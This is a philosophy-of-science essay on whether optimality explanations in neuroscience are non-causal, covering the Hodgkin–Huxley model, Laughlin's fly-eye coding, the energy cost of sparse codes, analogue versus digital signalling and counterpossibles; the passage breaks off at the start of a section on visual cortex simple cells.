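# Non-causal explanation in neuroscience and the optimisation principles of brains and trained networks

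## Explaining by mechanisms, by mathematics and by what is optimal

A non-causal explanation relies on something other than causes, such as a mathematical fact. Philosophers disagree about whether neuroscience has any. The main candidates are optimality explanations, in which a researcher accounts for a feature of a nervous system by showing that it is the best, or nearly the best, available solution to some problem, such as carrying a lot of information with little energy. Neuroscientists have offered such explanations for why so few neurons are active at once, how the brain's parts are arranged, and why grid cells fire in a hexagonal pattern as a rat crosses a floor. The calculations behind these explanations can leave out ion channels, neurotransmitters and other parts of the brain's mechanisms.

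Philosophers call the phenomenon to be explained the explanandum and whatever explains it the explanans. In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, Thompson stresses that an explanation answers a why-question about a phenomenon, not an object, so "explaining the brain" can only be shorthand for explaining the many things brains do. This matters for optimality because two explanations that seem to compete may have different explananda.

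An account from the 1940s held that to explain a fact is to derive it from laws and particular circumstances. But some derivations that fit this account don't explain anything. One can derive a coming storm from a falling barometer and the right regularities, yet the barometer does not explain the storm. Many philosophers concluded that the account was missing causation, and some went on to hold that all explanation is causal. *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?* (Lange, 2013) collects several statements of this view, including David Lewis's thesis that "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history".

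### Mechanisms and the nerve impulse

In neuroscience, proponents of the causal view usually favour mechanistic explanations, which name the parts of a system, what they do, and how their organisation produces the phenomenon. Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* uses the action potential, or nerve impulse, as its test case. At rest, the inside of a neuron is about 60 to 70 millivolts below the outside. When the neuron fires, its membrane briefly lets sodium and potassium ions through. The voltage rises sharply to about +35 millivolts, then falls below its resting value. For a short time afterwards, the cell is hard to excite again.

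In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published an equation for the total current $I$ across the membrane of the squid's giant axon, a nerve fibre thick enough to experiment on:

$$I = C_M\frac{dV}{dt} + G_K n^4 (V - V_K) + G_{Na} m^3 h\,(V - V_{Na}) + G_l (V - V_l)$$

The first term is the current that charges the membrane. The next two are the potassium and sodium currents, and the last is a small leak of other ions. Each $G$ is the membrane's maximum conductance for that current, and each bracket is the difference between the voltage $V$ and the value at which that current would stop. The hard part was finding rules for $n$, $m$ and $h$, which vary with voltage and time and scale the potassium and sodium currents. With the right rules, Hodgkin and Huxley could reproduce the impulse's shape, its threshold, its speed along the fibre and the refractory period after it.

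Craver holds that the equation still did not explain the action potential, and that Hodgkin and Huxley knew this. They had chosen the number of variables and their powers to fit the recordings, and they warned that the fit was no evidence for "anything more than an empirical description". Equations of a quite different form would have fit as well. They pictured three particles that must move into place to let sodium through and a fourth that can block it, so that $m^3h$ is the probability that the way is open. They had no evidence for these particles. The explanation came later, when Bertil Hille and others worked out that the membrane contains ion channels, proteins that change shape to open and close pores for particular ions.

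Craver argues that an equation alone does not show which variable is the cause and which is the effect. On his view, the equation can express conductance as depending on voltage and still be only a description. Similarly, the formula linking a pendulum's length to its period can be used to calculate either from the other, but only the length explains the period. Craver does accept that the equation explains a good deal when combined with what physiologists know about ions, membranes and channels.

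David Kaplan and Craver made this a general requirement in 2011, called model-to-mechanism mapping, or 3M. The variables in an explanatory model must correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism that produces the phenomenon, and the mathematical relations between them must correspond to causal relations between those parts. In 1952, $n$, $m$ and $h$ did not meet this standard because nothing identifiable corresponded to them. 3M does not require every detail, and Craver thinks a complete description of a mechanism would be unwieldy and would not help anyone understand it. But a model must keep some parts and some causal relations. Optimality explanations look vulnerable here because their variables are often quantities like "information" or "total wire length", which do not correspond to any single component of the brain.

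### What-if questions

Craver gives a practical reason to care whether a model that predicts well also describes a mechanism. He draws on the philosopher James Woodward's 2003 account, in which an explanation is what lets us answer what-if questions about how the thing being explained would differ if the things that explain it were different. The Hodgkin–Huxley equation lets us answer some of these questions. Knowledge of the channels lets us answer more, such as what happens to the impulse if a stretch of membrane has fewer channels, or if the poison tetrodotoxin blocks the sodium channels (the impulse fails). On this view, explanation comes in degrees, and a deeper explanation covers a wider range of circumstances.

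Woodward calls the dependence causal when an intervention could produce the change. An intervention is an idealised manipulation that alters one variable and affects another only through the first. Applying tetrodotoxin is close to an intervention on sodium conductance. Pushing a barometer's needle by hand is an intervention on the reading, but this does not change the weather, so the reading does not cause the storm.

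Something can therefore pass the test for being an explanation but fail the test for being a causal one, as Woodward himself noticed. According to one hypothesis, planets keep stable orbits because space-time has four dimensions, and the orbits would be unstable in five. This answers a what-if question, but no manipulation, however idealised, could give space-time an extra dimension. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta has since argued that some explanations of neural codes are non-causal for a similar reason, because they describe what would follow from mathematically impossible alternatives.

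### Twenty-three strawberries

The best-known example of a mathematical explanation of a physical event is Lange's, and it is deliberately trivial. A mother tries to share 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any, and she fails because 23 is not divisible by 3.

Lange thinks this explanation is non-causal even though it mentions causes. The numbers of strawberries and children are causes of the mother's failure. She would have succeeded with 24 strawberries, and someone could intervene to add one, so the numbers pass Woodward's test for causes, as well as the tests of several other theories of causation. In Lange's view, however, having three children helps to explain the failure by helping to make success mathematically impossible, and its being a cause adds nothing to the explanation. The arithmetic would rule out an even division in a world with different laws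 of nature, or with no causal processes at all. An ordinary causal explanation shows that an outcome had to happen given the laws of nature, which could have been different. The mother could not have succeeded under any laws, and Lange thinks this stronger necessity explains why she failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* groups the case with others about whether a process is possible, including one where it is possible, arranging 81 stamps in a nine-by-nine square.

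Critics have replied that the explanation depends on causal facts after all, because it is a contingent truth that strawberries do not multiply or vanish when somebody hands them round. Lange answers that the question already takes the numbers as fixed. If a strawberry disappeared halfway through, the mother would no longer be attempting the task we asked about. This seems right about the question as Lange phrases it, though a critic can fairly say that it moves the causal facts from the answer into the question. Craver and Povich raise a different objection in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, that explanation has a direction and Lange's necessity does not supply one. If a mother has shared all her strawberries evenly among three children, it follows just as necessarily that she did not start with 23, but her success in sharing them does not explain how many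 she had.

### The parts of an optimality explanation

Honeycomb is an example closer to biology than the strawberries. A common explanation of why bees build hexagonal cells is that making wax takes bees a lot of energy, and a hexagonal grid divides a flat surface into equal areas with the least total length of wall, as the mathematician Thomas Hales proved in 1999. Some philosophers have offered this as a mathematical explanation. Lange argues that it is an ordinary causal explanation that uses some geometry, because it describes selection pressures on the ancestors of today's bees. He would accept a mathematical explanation of a narrower fact, that bees would use at least as much wax if they divided the comb into equal areas in any other way, because this fact is an instance of Hales's theorem.

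The honeycomb argument already contains everything an optimality explanation needs. There is an *objective*, the quantity to maximise or minimise, in this case wax. There are *constraints*, the limits that every candidate must respect: cells of equal area, a flat comb, thin walls. There is a *strategy set*, the range of alternatives among which one looks for the best, here all the ways of carving up the plane. Somebody then calculates the optimum. In symbols, if $S$ is the set of strategies that respect the constraints and $F(x)$ is the score of strategy $x$ on the objective, the optimum is

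$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x \in S} F(x),$$

that is, whichever $x$ in $S$ gives the highest $F$ (for a cost like wax, the lowest). The last step is to go and look at the real system and see how near it comes to $x^{*}$.

Hales's theorem is part of the calculation and is beyond dispute, but the other elements are hypotheses. An investigator who picks the wrong objective, or leaves a feasible strategy out of $S$, will correctly compute the optimum for a problem that the organism does not have. An investigator who is free to adjust the objective after seeing the data can make almost any trait come out as optimal, so a good optimality explanation needs independent evidence for these hypotheses.

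### The fly's eye

*A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity* (Laughlin, 1981) gave neuroscience an example that is still the model for others. It tests efficient coding, the hypothesis that neurons represent signals so as to carry the most information for the resources they use. The paper studies the large monopolar cells of the fly's compound eye, which receive their input directly from the light-detecting cells. They respond to contrast, which is how much brighter or darker a point is than its background, with a smoothly varying voltage instead of impulses. Because this voltage has a minimum and a maximum, the problem is how the cell should spread the contrasts of the outside world over a limited range.

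Suppose the cell had four response levels. Information theory measures the capacity of a set of responses by its entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the fraction of the time the cell spends at level $i$. If the cell uses all four equally often, $H$ is 2 bits. If it spends 70 per cent of its time at one level and 10 per cent at each of the others, $H$ falls to about 1.36 bits, because it makes little use of three of its levels.

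Bialek (2002), in *Thinking about the brain*, gives the derivation for a continuous voltage. Let the response be $V = g(c) + \xi$, where $c$ is the contrast, $g$ is the response curve we are free to choose, and $\xi$ is a small amount of noise, the same at every contrast. The information that $V$ carries about $c$ is the entropy of $V$ minus the entropy of the noise. The noise term does not depend on $g$, so the best curve is whichever one makes the entropy of $V$ largest, and for a quantity confined between $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$ that means a flat distribution, with every voltage equally common. Since small noise hardly blurs the responses, the probability of a narrow band of contrasts must equal the probability of the band of voltages it maps to, $P(V)\,dV = P(c)\,dc$. Put in the flat distribution for $P(V)$ and the slope of the curve follows,

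$$\frac{dg}{dc} = (V_{\max} - V_{\min})\,P(c),$$

and then, measuring response from the bottom of the range, the curve itself:

$$g(c) = (V_{\max} - V_{\min}) \int_{c_{\min}}^{c} P(c')\,dc'.$$

The integral is the cumulative distribution of contrasts, the fraction of contrasts in the environment that lie below $c$. The cell's response should therefore encode a contrast's percentile. The response curve should be steep where contrasts are common, so that small differences between them produce clearly different responses, and shallow where they are rare.

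Laughlin tested this with two sets of measurements. He built an electronic light detector with an aperture and colour sensitivity matched to the fly's retina, and scanned it across natural scenes of woodland and lakeside to find how often each contrast occurs. He then recorded from six of the cells as a light-emitting diode stepped to different brightnesses, and took the peak voltage of each response. When he laid the response curve over the cumulative distribution of contrasts, the two nearly coincided. Laughlin writes that one "approximates to" the other; Bialek calls the agreement remarkable and points out that there are no free parameters. The result is strong because the predicted curve was derived from the scenes alone and could not be adjusted to fit the recordings.

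We can also use the explanation to answer what-if questions. If flies lived among different contrasts, a different curve would be best, and we could work out which. As light fades in the evening, leaves and bark still reflect the same proportions of it, so the distribution of intensities shifts on a logarithmic scale without changing shape. The best response curve should shift with it. Bialek reports rough agreement with experiments on light and dark adaptation in many kinds of visual neuron.

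Later work has made the fit look less settled. In *Bayesian efficient coding*, first circulated as a preprint in 2017, Park and Pillow (2026) reanalysed Laughlin's published curves to test whether an objective other than maximal information would predict the responses better. They start from the fact that information does not depend on how large a mistake is. In their example of a four-option exam, one code always narrows the options to two that are equally likely to be right, while another identifies the right option 80 per cent of the time and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. The first code carries more information (1 bit against 0.96) but scores 50 per cent on the exam, compared with 80 per cent for the second.

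Park and Pillow therefore tried a family of objectives that minimise $|c - \hat{c}|^p$, where $\hat{c}$ is the best estimate of the contrast $c$ from the cell's response. Setting $p = 2$ gives the squared error, and as $p$ shrinks towards zero the objective becomes Laughlin's. Setting $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$ fitted the cell's response curve best. Across ten points on the curve, the root-mean-square error (with the full response range as 1) was 0.051 for maximal information and 0.015 for $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The cell uses its middle voltages somewhat more, and its extremes somewhat less, than an information-maximiser would.

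Park and Pillow picked the exponent because it fitted the data, whereas Laughlin's test was striking because it fitted nothing. Schaffner, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes*, imagined a fly choosing between two items, such as flowers, whose contrast is a guide to their food value. They derived the response curve that loses the least food through wrong choices. It has no adjustable parameters and matches Laughlin's recordings almost perfectly. It is also the same curve as the one for $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$, which gives Park and Pillow's choice some independent support. But Schaffner and colleagues call their own fly result anecdotal, because nobody knows how contrast relates to survival for a blowfly. Ten points averaged from six cells are also too little data to decide between objectives with much confidence. The broader claim, that the shape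 of the curve depends on the statistics of natural scenes, is better supported than the specific claim about what the cell optimises, because all the proposed objectives share it.

### How it works and why it is like this

The derivation of the fly's curve doesn't refer to what the cell is made of. Those details help answer a different question, which is how the cell amplifies the signal from the photoreceptors. Laughlin and Osorio (1989) investigated this in *Mechanisms for Neural Signal Enhancement* by measuring electrical conductance in the same cells. The photoreceptors release a transmitter, probably histamine, which opens the monopolar cell to chloride ions, and an array of high-gain synapses amplifies the signal. A second process subtracts the steady background, mainly by shutting down the photoreceptors' input before it reaches the cell. The monopolar cell itself mostly adds up the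 input it receives.

This explains how the cell works. It would satisfy 3M, and it lets us answer what-if questions about drugs and damaged synapses. But it doesn't explain why the response curve has its particular shape rather than a straighter or steeper one, since histamine and chloride could presumably have produced those too. The optimality argument explains the shape but not how the cell produces it, and would apply unchanged to a cell with a different transmitter, or to a camera.

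Craver calls an explanation constitutive when it accounts for what a system does by the properties and activities of its parts, as the chloride explanation does. An etiological explanation accounts for a thing by the history that produced it, such as evolution, learning or training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) treats both as mechanistic explanations. Asking why something is the way it is seems to call for a history, and for the fly a full history would include generations of ancestors whose eyes served them better or worse. Laughlin's calculation includes no such history, though most biologists would add some by assuming that natural selection favoured flies whose cells came closer to the optimum. Philosophers disagree about whether the calculation explains anything without that assumption, and whether the explanation is causal with it.

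The addition also shows that "optimal" is ambiguous. A feature is *optimised* if some process has pushed it towards an objective, and *optimal* if it is the best option in the strategy set. Neither implies the other, since a feature can reach an optimum by luck, and a process can push a feature towards an optimum without reaching it. Lange notes that the three-dimensional shape of real honeycomb cells is very close to, but not exactly, the most economical one. Perhaps no bee ever had the nervous system to build the perfect cell, or the disadvantages of such a nervous system would have outweighed the benefit of the wax it saved, or chance played a part. In each case, the comb would be optimised but not optimal. The fly's small departure from the cumulative distribution also has more than one possible explanation. Park and Pillow read it as a sign that the cell has a different objective, but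 evolution could equally have brought the cell most of the way to the optimum for Laughlin's objective.

Training sets an artificial neural network's connection strengths by adjusting them step by step to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures the network's errors on its training data. The training code therefore specifies the objective, which a biologist studying a brain has to guess. But the network's features are, as Thompson observes, learned and not designed, so someone who can read every connection strength still has something left to explain. As Laughlin did for the fly, one can ask whether the network's solution is a good one for its objective, given its limits, and how close training came to the best one.

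## The energy cost of neural codes

In Laughlin's fly study, the limit was one cell's voltage range. A group of cells also has a limited energy supply. The human brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses 20 per cent of its calories, according to *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*. In 2001 Laughlin and the physiologist David Attwell estimated how much energy a neuron uses for each step of signalling. They used these estimates to explain why brains use *sparse* codes, in which only a small share of the cells are active at any moment. Their explanation combines pure mathematics with empirical estimates of energy use, so we can ask how much it depends on each.

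### Signalling one of a hundred conditions

Suppose a group of neurons has to signal which of 100 conditions holds, such as which sound an animal is hearing. Each cell is either active or silent. Every cell uses an amount of energy $R$ to maintain its resting voltage, and each active cell uses an extra $A$. Attwell and Laughlin counted both in molecules of ATP (adenosine triphosphate), the fuel that cells use to pump ions and do other work.

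The simplest scheme, a local code, gives each condition a cell of its own. It needs 100 cells, with one active at a time, and costs $100R + A$. If two cells are active at a time, each condition can have its own pair instead. The number of ways to choose $k$ active cells from $n$ is

$$\binom{n}{k} = \frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!},$$

so 15 cells make 105 pairs, which is enough, and the cost is $15R + 2A$. With three active at a time, 10 cells make 120 triples and cost $10R + 3A$. Which code is cheapest depends on how $A$ compares with $R$. The last three columns give the total cost in units of $R$, with the lowest in bold.

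| Active cells | Cells needed | Cost | $A = R$ | $A = 10R$ | $A = 100R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $100R + A$ | 101 | 110 | **200** |
| 2 | 15 | $15R + 2A$ | 17 | **35** | 215 |
| 3 | 10 | $10R + 3A$ | **13** | 40 | 310 |

When $A = R$, activating a second cell cuts energy use almost sixfold, because the group needs 85 fewer resting cells. When $A = 100R$, the local code uses less energy, because keeping those 85 cells at rest takes less energy than activating one more.

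The most efficient code depends on the ratio of $A$ to $R$. A code with four active cells needs a group of nine, which gives 126 combinations and uses $9R + 4A$ of energy. Eight cells are too few because they give at most 70 combinations, however many are active. The four-cell code uses the least energy when $A$ is below $R$, the three-cell code when $A$ is between $R$ and $5R$, the two-cell code between $5R$ and $85R$, and the local code above $85R$. We can calculate these break-even points by counting alone, but we cannot calculate the ratio of $A$ to $R$ in a real neuron that way.

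The most energy-efficient code is not always sparse. When $A = R$, it has three cells in ten active, or four in nine. A larger group with a smaller share of its cells active uses less energy for activity but more for resting cells. *Energy Efficient Neural Codes* (Levy and Baxter, 1996) had already shown that the codes with the largest capacity are not in general the best once energy use is taken into account.

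A short derivation extends the point to large numbers of conditions. Let $p$ be the share of cells active and let $r = A/R$. A large group of $n$ cells can signal about $2^{nH(p)}$ conditions, where $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the entropy of a cell that is active a fraction $p$ of the time. The group costs $nR(1 + rp)$. To signal a fixed number of conditions $M$, it needs $n = \log_2 M / H(p)$ cells, so the cheapest code minimises $(1 + rp)/H(p)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

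$$p = (1-p)^{1+r}.$$

If activity uses no extra energy, $r = 0$ and the best share is one half, which also gives the largest capacity. The best share falls to about 38 per cent when $r = 1$, 16 per cent when $r = 10$ and 3 per cent when $r = 100$. *The Relationship between Sparseness and Energy Consumption of Neural Networks* likewise puts the best share below 10 per cent when signalling uses 70 to 100 times as much energy as upkeep.

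### What an active cell costs

The size of $A$ depends on how fast the active cell fires. Attwell and Laughlin estimated that $A$ equals $R$ at 0.62 hertz (impulses per second). If $A$ rises in proportion to the firing rate, it reaches $10R$ at about 6 hertz and $100R$ at about 62 hertz. At 4 hertz, their assumed average for the cortex, $A$ is about $6.5R$. Energy use is then about $28R$ for the two-cell code and about $29R$ for the three-cell code.

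Later measurements changed these figures. When an impulse's inward sodium current and outward potassium current overlap, they cancel electrically, but the cell must still use ATP to pump the ions back. In the squid's giant axon, this overlap raises sodium entry to four times the theoretical minimum, and Attwell and Laughlin applied that factor to mammals. In 2009 physiologists found that the factor is only 1.24 in the pyramidal cells of mammalian cortex. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012) recalculated the budget with the new value in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*. The estimated share of the cortex's signalling energy used for impulses fell from 47 to 21 per cent, while the share for receptors on the receiving side of synapses rose from 34 to 50 per cent and the share for resting potentials from 13 to 20 per cent.

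These shares allow a rough update of the table. In the old budget, everything except the resting potential took 87 per cent of the energy at 4 hertz. That is 6.7 times the resting share and implies that $A = R$ at 0.6 hertz, close to the published figure. In the new budget the ratio is 80 to 20, so $A$ is about $4R$ at 4 hertz and equals $R$ at about 1 hertz. The three-cell code now uses $22R$ and the two-cell code $23R$. The best code changed because physiologists had learned more about ion channels, while the number of cells each code needs stayed the same. The margins are too narrow to predict how many cells a real brain should use.

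The result also depends on what counts as upkeep. Cells spend energy on housekeeping, such as replacing proteins, whether or not they signal. Howarth and colleagues leave this out of their main budget but give a second one in which it uses a quarter of all energy. If we add housekeeping to $R$, then $A$ is only about $1.5R$ at 4 hertz, and the two are equal at nearly 3 hertz. The energy used by some signalling processes is also uncertain. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* suggests that earlier budgets may have underestimated the energy needed to recycle the vesicles that hold neurotransmitter. The budget for the cortex also treats every neuron as excitatory. In *Direct energy consumption by inhibitory GABAA receptors*, Menzikov, Zaichenko and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that some inhibitory receptors consume ATP directly.

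Differences between kinds of neuron are larger than any of these corrections. In the cerebellum, Howarth and colleagues estimate that the tiny granule cells use 71 per cent of their signalling energy to maintain the resting potential, while the large Purkinje cells use 9 per cent. Kunz and Straka (2024), in *Differential energetic profile of signal processing in central vestibular neurons*, calculated the energy use of neurons that process head movements in frogs. These cells leak a lot of current, and each uses 3 to 5 billion ATP molecules a second to maintain its resting voltage, compared with 0.5 to 1 billion to generate impulses. Keeping most of these cells silent would therefore save little energy. If energy explains sparse coding, it should explain it better in some parts of the brain than in others, and comparing them would help test the explanation.

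Energy can also serve as a constraint in the explanation, without any claim that the brain minimises its use. The brain's energy supply limits how many neurons can be active together. Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert (2026), in *Binary Sparse Codes*, cite Attwell and Laughlin's estimate that at most about 15 per cent can be, and Peter Lennie's 2003 estimate of well under 1 per cent. Both estimates predate the discovery that mammalian nerve impulses use little energy. Such a limit would explain why activity is not denser, but would not show that the actual level is the best one.

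### Precision and hunger

Some combinations of active cells may serve an animal better than others, a difference that the sum for 100 conditions leaves out. If the conditions are directions of movement, it helps if neighbouring directions share active cells, because a small error will then produce a nearby direction rather than a random one. Ramos and colleagues compared four methods of turning images into patterns of active and silent units, and measured how well each method gave similar images similar patterns. All the codes had a fixed number of active units, but some methods reused the same few units while others spread activity evenly. The methods that best preserved similarity spread activity less evenly. One method, which learns from local activity much as synapses might, preserved some similarity while spreading activity almost as evenly as a random code. These results are about algorithms,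 not brains, but they show that a code can have enough combinations and still be a poor one.

In *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022) recorded from the visual cortex of food-restricted mice and found that it saved energy by coding visual information less precisely. The neurons' synaptic receptors let less current through, which cut the ATP that synapses used by 29 per cent. The neurons still fired about as often as before, because their resting voltage moved closer to the firing threshold and their electrical resistance rose. But their responses became more variable. These neurons respond best to edges at a particular angle, and the range of angles that excited them widened by 32 per cent. The mice also became worse at telling fine visual details apart. The recordings came from males, and *Sex-specific resilience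 of neocortex to food restriction* reports that the response depends on sex.

A model that measures energy by counting impulses cannot represent this change, because the number of impulses hardly moved. Hung, Schwartz and colleagues (2025), in *Homeostatic Adaptation of Optimal Population Codes under Metabolic Stress*, looked for the best code when the energy budget shrinks but each neuron must keep its average firing rate. They described each neuron by its tuning curve, which plots its firing rate against the stimulus. If the objective is to carry the most information and the budget is $E$, the best curve has

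$$\text{height} \propto E^{1/\alpha}, \qquad \text{width} \propto E^{-1/\alpha},$$

where $\alpha \geq 1$ describes how steeply energy use rises with the height of the curve. As $E$ falls, the curve becomes lower and wider, as in the hungry mice. Earlier models predicted one of these changes or the other, but not both. Hung and colleagues built the constant firing rate into the model as a constraint, so the evidence for it lies in the shape of the curves and not in the steady firing.

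Restricting the mice's food is an ordinary manipulation, and it changed how much energy signalling used. At least one part of the explanation therefore answers causal what-if questions.

### Analogue, digital and hybrid signals

Energy also affects whether a neuron should send an analogue or a digital signal. An analogue signal varies continuously, like the voltage of the fly's monopolar cell, while a digital signal has two values, like the presence or absence of an impulse. Sarpeshkar (1998), in *Analog Versus Digital*, compared how the power each needs grows with the precision of the computation.

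An analogue wire can carry many bits at once, because each level of its voltage can mean something different. To distinguish more levels within the same range, however, it needs less noise. Engineers measure this precision by the signal-to-noise ratio $S/N$, the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. *Power, accuracy and noise aspects in CMOS mixed-signal*, a doctoral thesis on circuit design, derives the least power that an analogue circuit can use. The random motion of charges puts noise of power $kT/C$ on a capacitor, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, $T$ the temperature and $C$ the capacitance. The signal's power grows with the square of its voltage $V$, so $S/N$ grows as $CV^2/kT$. Charging the capacitor $f$ times a second takes power proportional to $fCV^2$. Together these give

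$$P_{\text{analogue}} \propto kTf \cdot \frac{S}{N}.$$

Ten times the signal-to-noise ratio therefore costs at least ten times the power. A digital system becomes more precise by using more bits, and in Sarpeshkar's equation its power grows only with the logarithm of the ratio:

$$P_{\text{digital}} = L_p \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right).$$

Here $L_p$ combines the number of devices that switch in each clock cycle, the clock frequency, the capacitance and the square of the supply voltage. Raising $S/N$ from 3 to 255 multiplies the analogue power by 85 but the digital power by only 4. But a digital system uses a good deal of power even at low precision, so an analogue system uses less power when a rough answer will do, and a digital system uses less when the answer must be exact. Designers of hardware for artificial neural networks face the same choice. Murmann (2020) explores analogue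 circuits for these networks partly because the networks tolerate small errors and can work with four bits of precision or fewer.

Sarpeshkar proposed that a hybrid of analogue and digital computation would use resources better than either alone. The hybrid computes in analogue stages, with brief digital steps between them that restore the signal before much noise builds up. It also spreads the information over many wires, each with a moderate signal-to-noise ratio. He thought the brain probably works this way. A neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive its inputs, combine graded voltages. The cell then sends an all-or-none impulse, which produces graded voltages in the next cell. On his proposal, this alternation helps to explain how the human brain runs on about 12 watts.

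The argument for the hybrid is less complete than the one for sparse codes. Sarpeshkar gave equations for analogue and digital systems but no curve of power against precision for the hybrid. The case for the hybrid rests on the qualitative point that digital steps add precision without requiring many more analogue components. Laughlin could compare the fly's response with a predicted curve, but for the hybrid there is no predicted optimum to compare a neuron with. The alternation could also have another explanation, since graded voltages fade over distance and a long nerve fibre needs impulses to carry a signal to its end.

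### What if there were no trade-off?

In 2018 Chirimuuta used the hybrid proposal to argue for non-causal explanation in neuroscience. Following Woodward, she asked what would be different if precision did not trade off against power and other resources. A hybrid would then have no advantage, and the brain could have been purely analogue or purely digital. The trade-off therefore makes a difference to whether the brain is a hybrid, which is the fact being explained.

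Chirimuuta holds that no intervention could remove the trade-off, because it follows from how information theory defines analogue and digital coding and not from empirical facts about particular objects. Any physical system that must send a given amount of information has to use resources or leave its signal more exposed to noise. Imagining a system without this trade-off would mean imagining different laws of information theory. The answer to the what-if question is therefore a counterpossible, a conditional whose "if" clause is impossible. Chirimuuta treats this as the distinguishing feature of a non-causal explanation and uses it to combine Woodward's account with Lange's.

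She does not deny that the brain's efficiency also has a causal explanation. Natural selection may explain why brains became efficient and reliable, while information theory explains why a hybrid is the efficient and reliable option. She argues that even if neither is enough alone, we can still identify a non-causal part of the full explanation.

We can apply the criterion to Attwell and Laughlin's calculation by supposing, impossibly, that choosing two cells at a time gave no more combinations than choosing one. A two-cell code would then need 100 cells and cost $100R + 2A$, more than the local code for any positive $A$. The advantage of the two-cell code therefore depends on a fact about counting that no experiment could change. This supports Chirimuuta's claim for one column of the table, the number of cells needed.

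Chirimuuta's own example is harder to defend, because the analogue curve depends on physics. A noisy channel with a given bandwidth needs a higher signal-to-noise ratio to carry more bits, which is a mathematical result. But the power needed to achieve that ratio depends on temperature, capacitance and voltage. ACM Queue describes thermal noise as the most fundamental limit on the accuracy of analogue circuits, and cooling a circuit reduces it. An engineer can therefore change the point at which digital starts to use less energy than analogue. Even a world with no thermal noise is logically possible. In later work Woodward allows interventions that break the laws of physics, provided the result is logically possible. By that standard, some ways of removing the trade-off are extreme interventions rather than counterpossibles. Chirimuuta could reply that only the mathematical result is non-causal.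 But that result does not favour a hybrid unless it is combined with physical energy requirements.

On the standard account, a what-if claim is true if its "then" clause holds in the possible situations most like ours in which its "if" clause is true. A counterpossible has an impossible "if" clause, so there are no such situations, and the claim counts as true whatever follows the "then". "If 15 cells did not make 105 pairs, the local code would be best" would be true, but so would "If 15 cells did not make 105 pairs, the local code would be worst". On this account, counterpossibles could not identify what makes a difference to anything.

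Jenny (2016), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, argues that the standard account is wrong about this. His case comes from the theory of computation, where mathematicians study problems that no program can solve and can show that a solution to one would yield a solution to a second but not to a third. These look like conditionals with impossible "if" clauses, some true and some false. *The counterpossibles of science* replies that scientists can reason from an assumption to its consequences while ignoring that it is impossible, without committing themselves to any special kind of truth. Chirimuuta's criterion needs something like Jenny's view, but the sum for 100 conditions does not, since one can calculate how much energy each code uses without asking what would happen if arithmetic were different.

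### What if the brain used another code?

The philosopher Abel Wajnerman Paz raised a different objection in 2019. To show that a code is the best, one must show that the alternatives are worse, which means asking, for example, how much energy the brain would use with a local code. The table gives $100R + A$. This is an ordinary what-if question, because a system with a local code is possible, just as purely digital computers are. The answer also relies on the actual mathematics of combinations and would make no sense if that mathematics changed. Chirimuuta's criterion therefore does not classify such questions as non-causal, yet they are part of what it means to call a code optimal, so they seem to fall within the part of the explanation that she hoped to isolate as non-causal.

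Wajnerman Paz does not conclude that the explanation is causal, because standard examples of mathematical explanation also tell us what would happen in other possible situations. Jansson and Saatsi (2017) pointed out that Lange's strawberry example tells us what would have changed if the number of strawberries had been different. If that explanation is non-causal, telling us what would happen in another possible situation is not enough to make an explanation causal.

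Wajnerman Paz's repair separates two ways of changing an outcome, using terms from neuroscience. *Driving* changes an input while the rule linking it to the outcome stays fixed, and *modulating* changes the rule. Raising the firing rate of one neuron drives the response of the next. Dopamine can modulate the link between them by making the second neuron respond more strongly to the same input. This relation is causal because an experimenter can alter both the input and the rule. But if the rule is a mathematical truth, one can change only the input, and a change to the rule is a counterpossible. Wajnerman Paz argues that every claim about the input presupposes the rule, so the input is non-causal as well. On his account, the choice of code is therefore a non-causal difference-maker, even though brains could have used other codes.

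The repair works for the link between a code and the number of cells it needs. Switching from one active cell to two reduces the number from 100 to 15, and nobody can modulate the rule for counting pairs. But the explanation is about energy, and the rule that links a code to its energy cost is

$$\text{cost} = nR + kA,$$

where counting fixes $n$ for each $k$, but $R$ and $A$ depend on ion channels, pumps and synapses. Food restriction changes what synapses cost, and with it the amount of energy that a given code uses. By Wajnerman Paz's own test, this relation is more like the dopamine example than the strawberries.

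One could still divide the explanation into a non-causal step from the code to the number of cells and a causal step from cells to energy. This seems the most accurate description of Attwell and Laughlin's calculation. The mathematical step explains why, when $A = 10R$, the two-cell code uses less energy than the other two in the table. To explain why most cells in a particular brain area stay silent, one also needs to know how much energy cells use there and have some reason to think that evolution or learning responded to that energy use.

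## Edge-detecting cells in primary visual cortex

Attwell and Laughlin started from one objective, signalling with little energy, and the hard part was finding out how much energy cells use. For the edge-detecting cells of the visual cortex, physiologists have detailed measurements and an equation that fits them well. The hard part is identifying the objective, because at least two quite different ones predict receptive fields of roughly the observed shape. Craver argued that fitting the data well did not make the Hodgkin–Huxley equation an explanation, and the same applies here. If several objectives lead to much the same equation, it is unclear which of them explains the cells.

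### Simple cells

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. From the late 1950s, the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the V1 of cats while showing the animals spots, bars and edges. Each cell responded only to light in a small patch of the visual field, its *receptive field*. Many cells hardly responded to diffuse light but responded strongly to a bar or edge at a particular angle.

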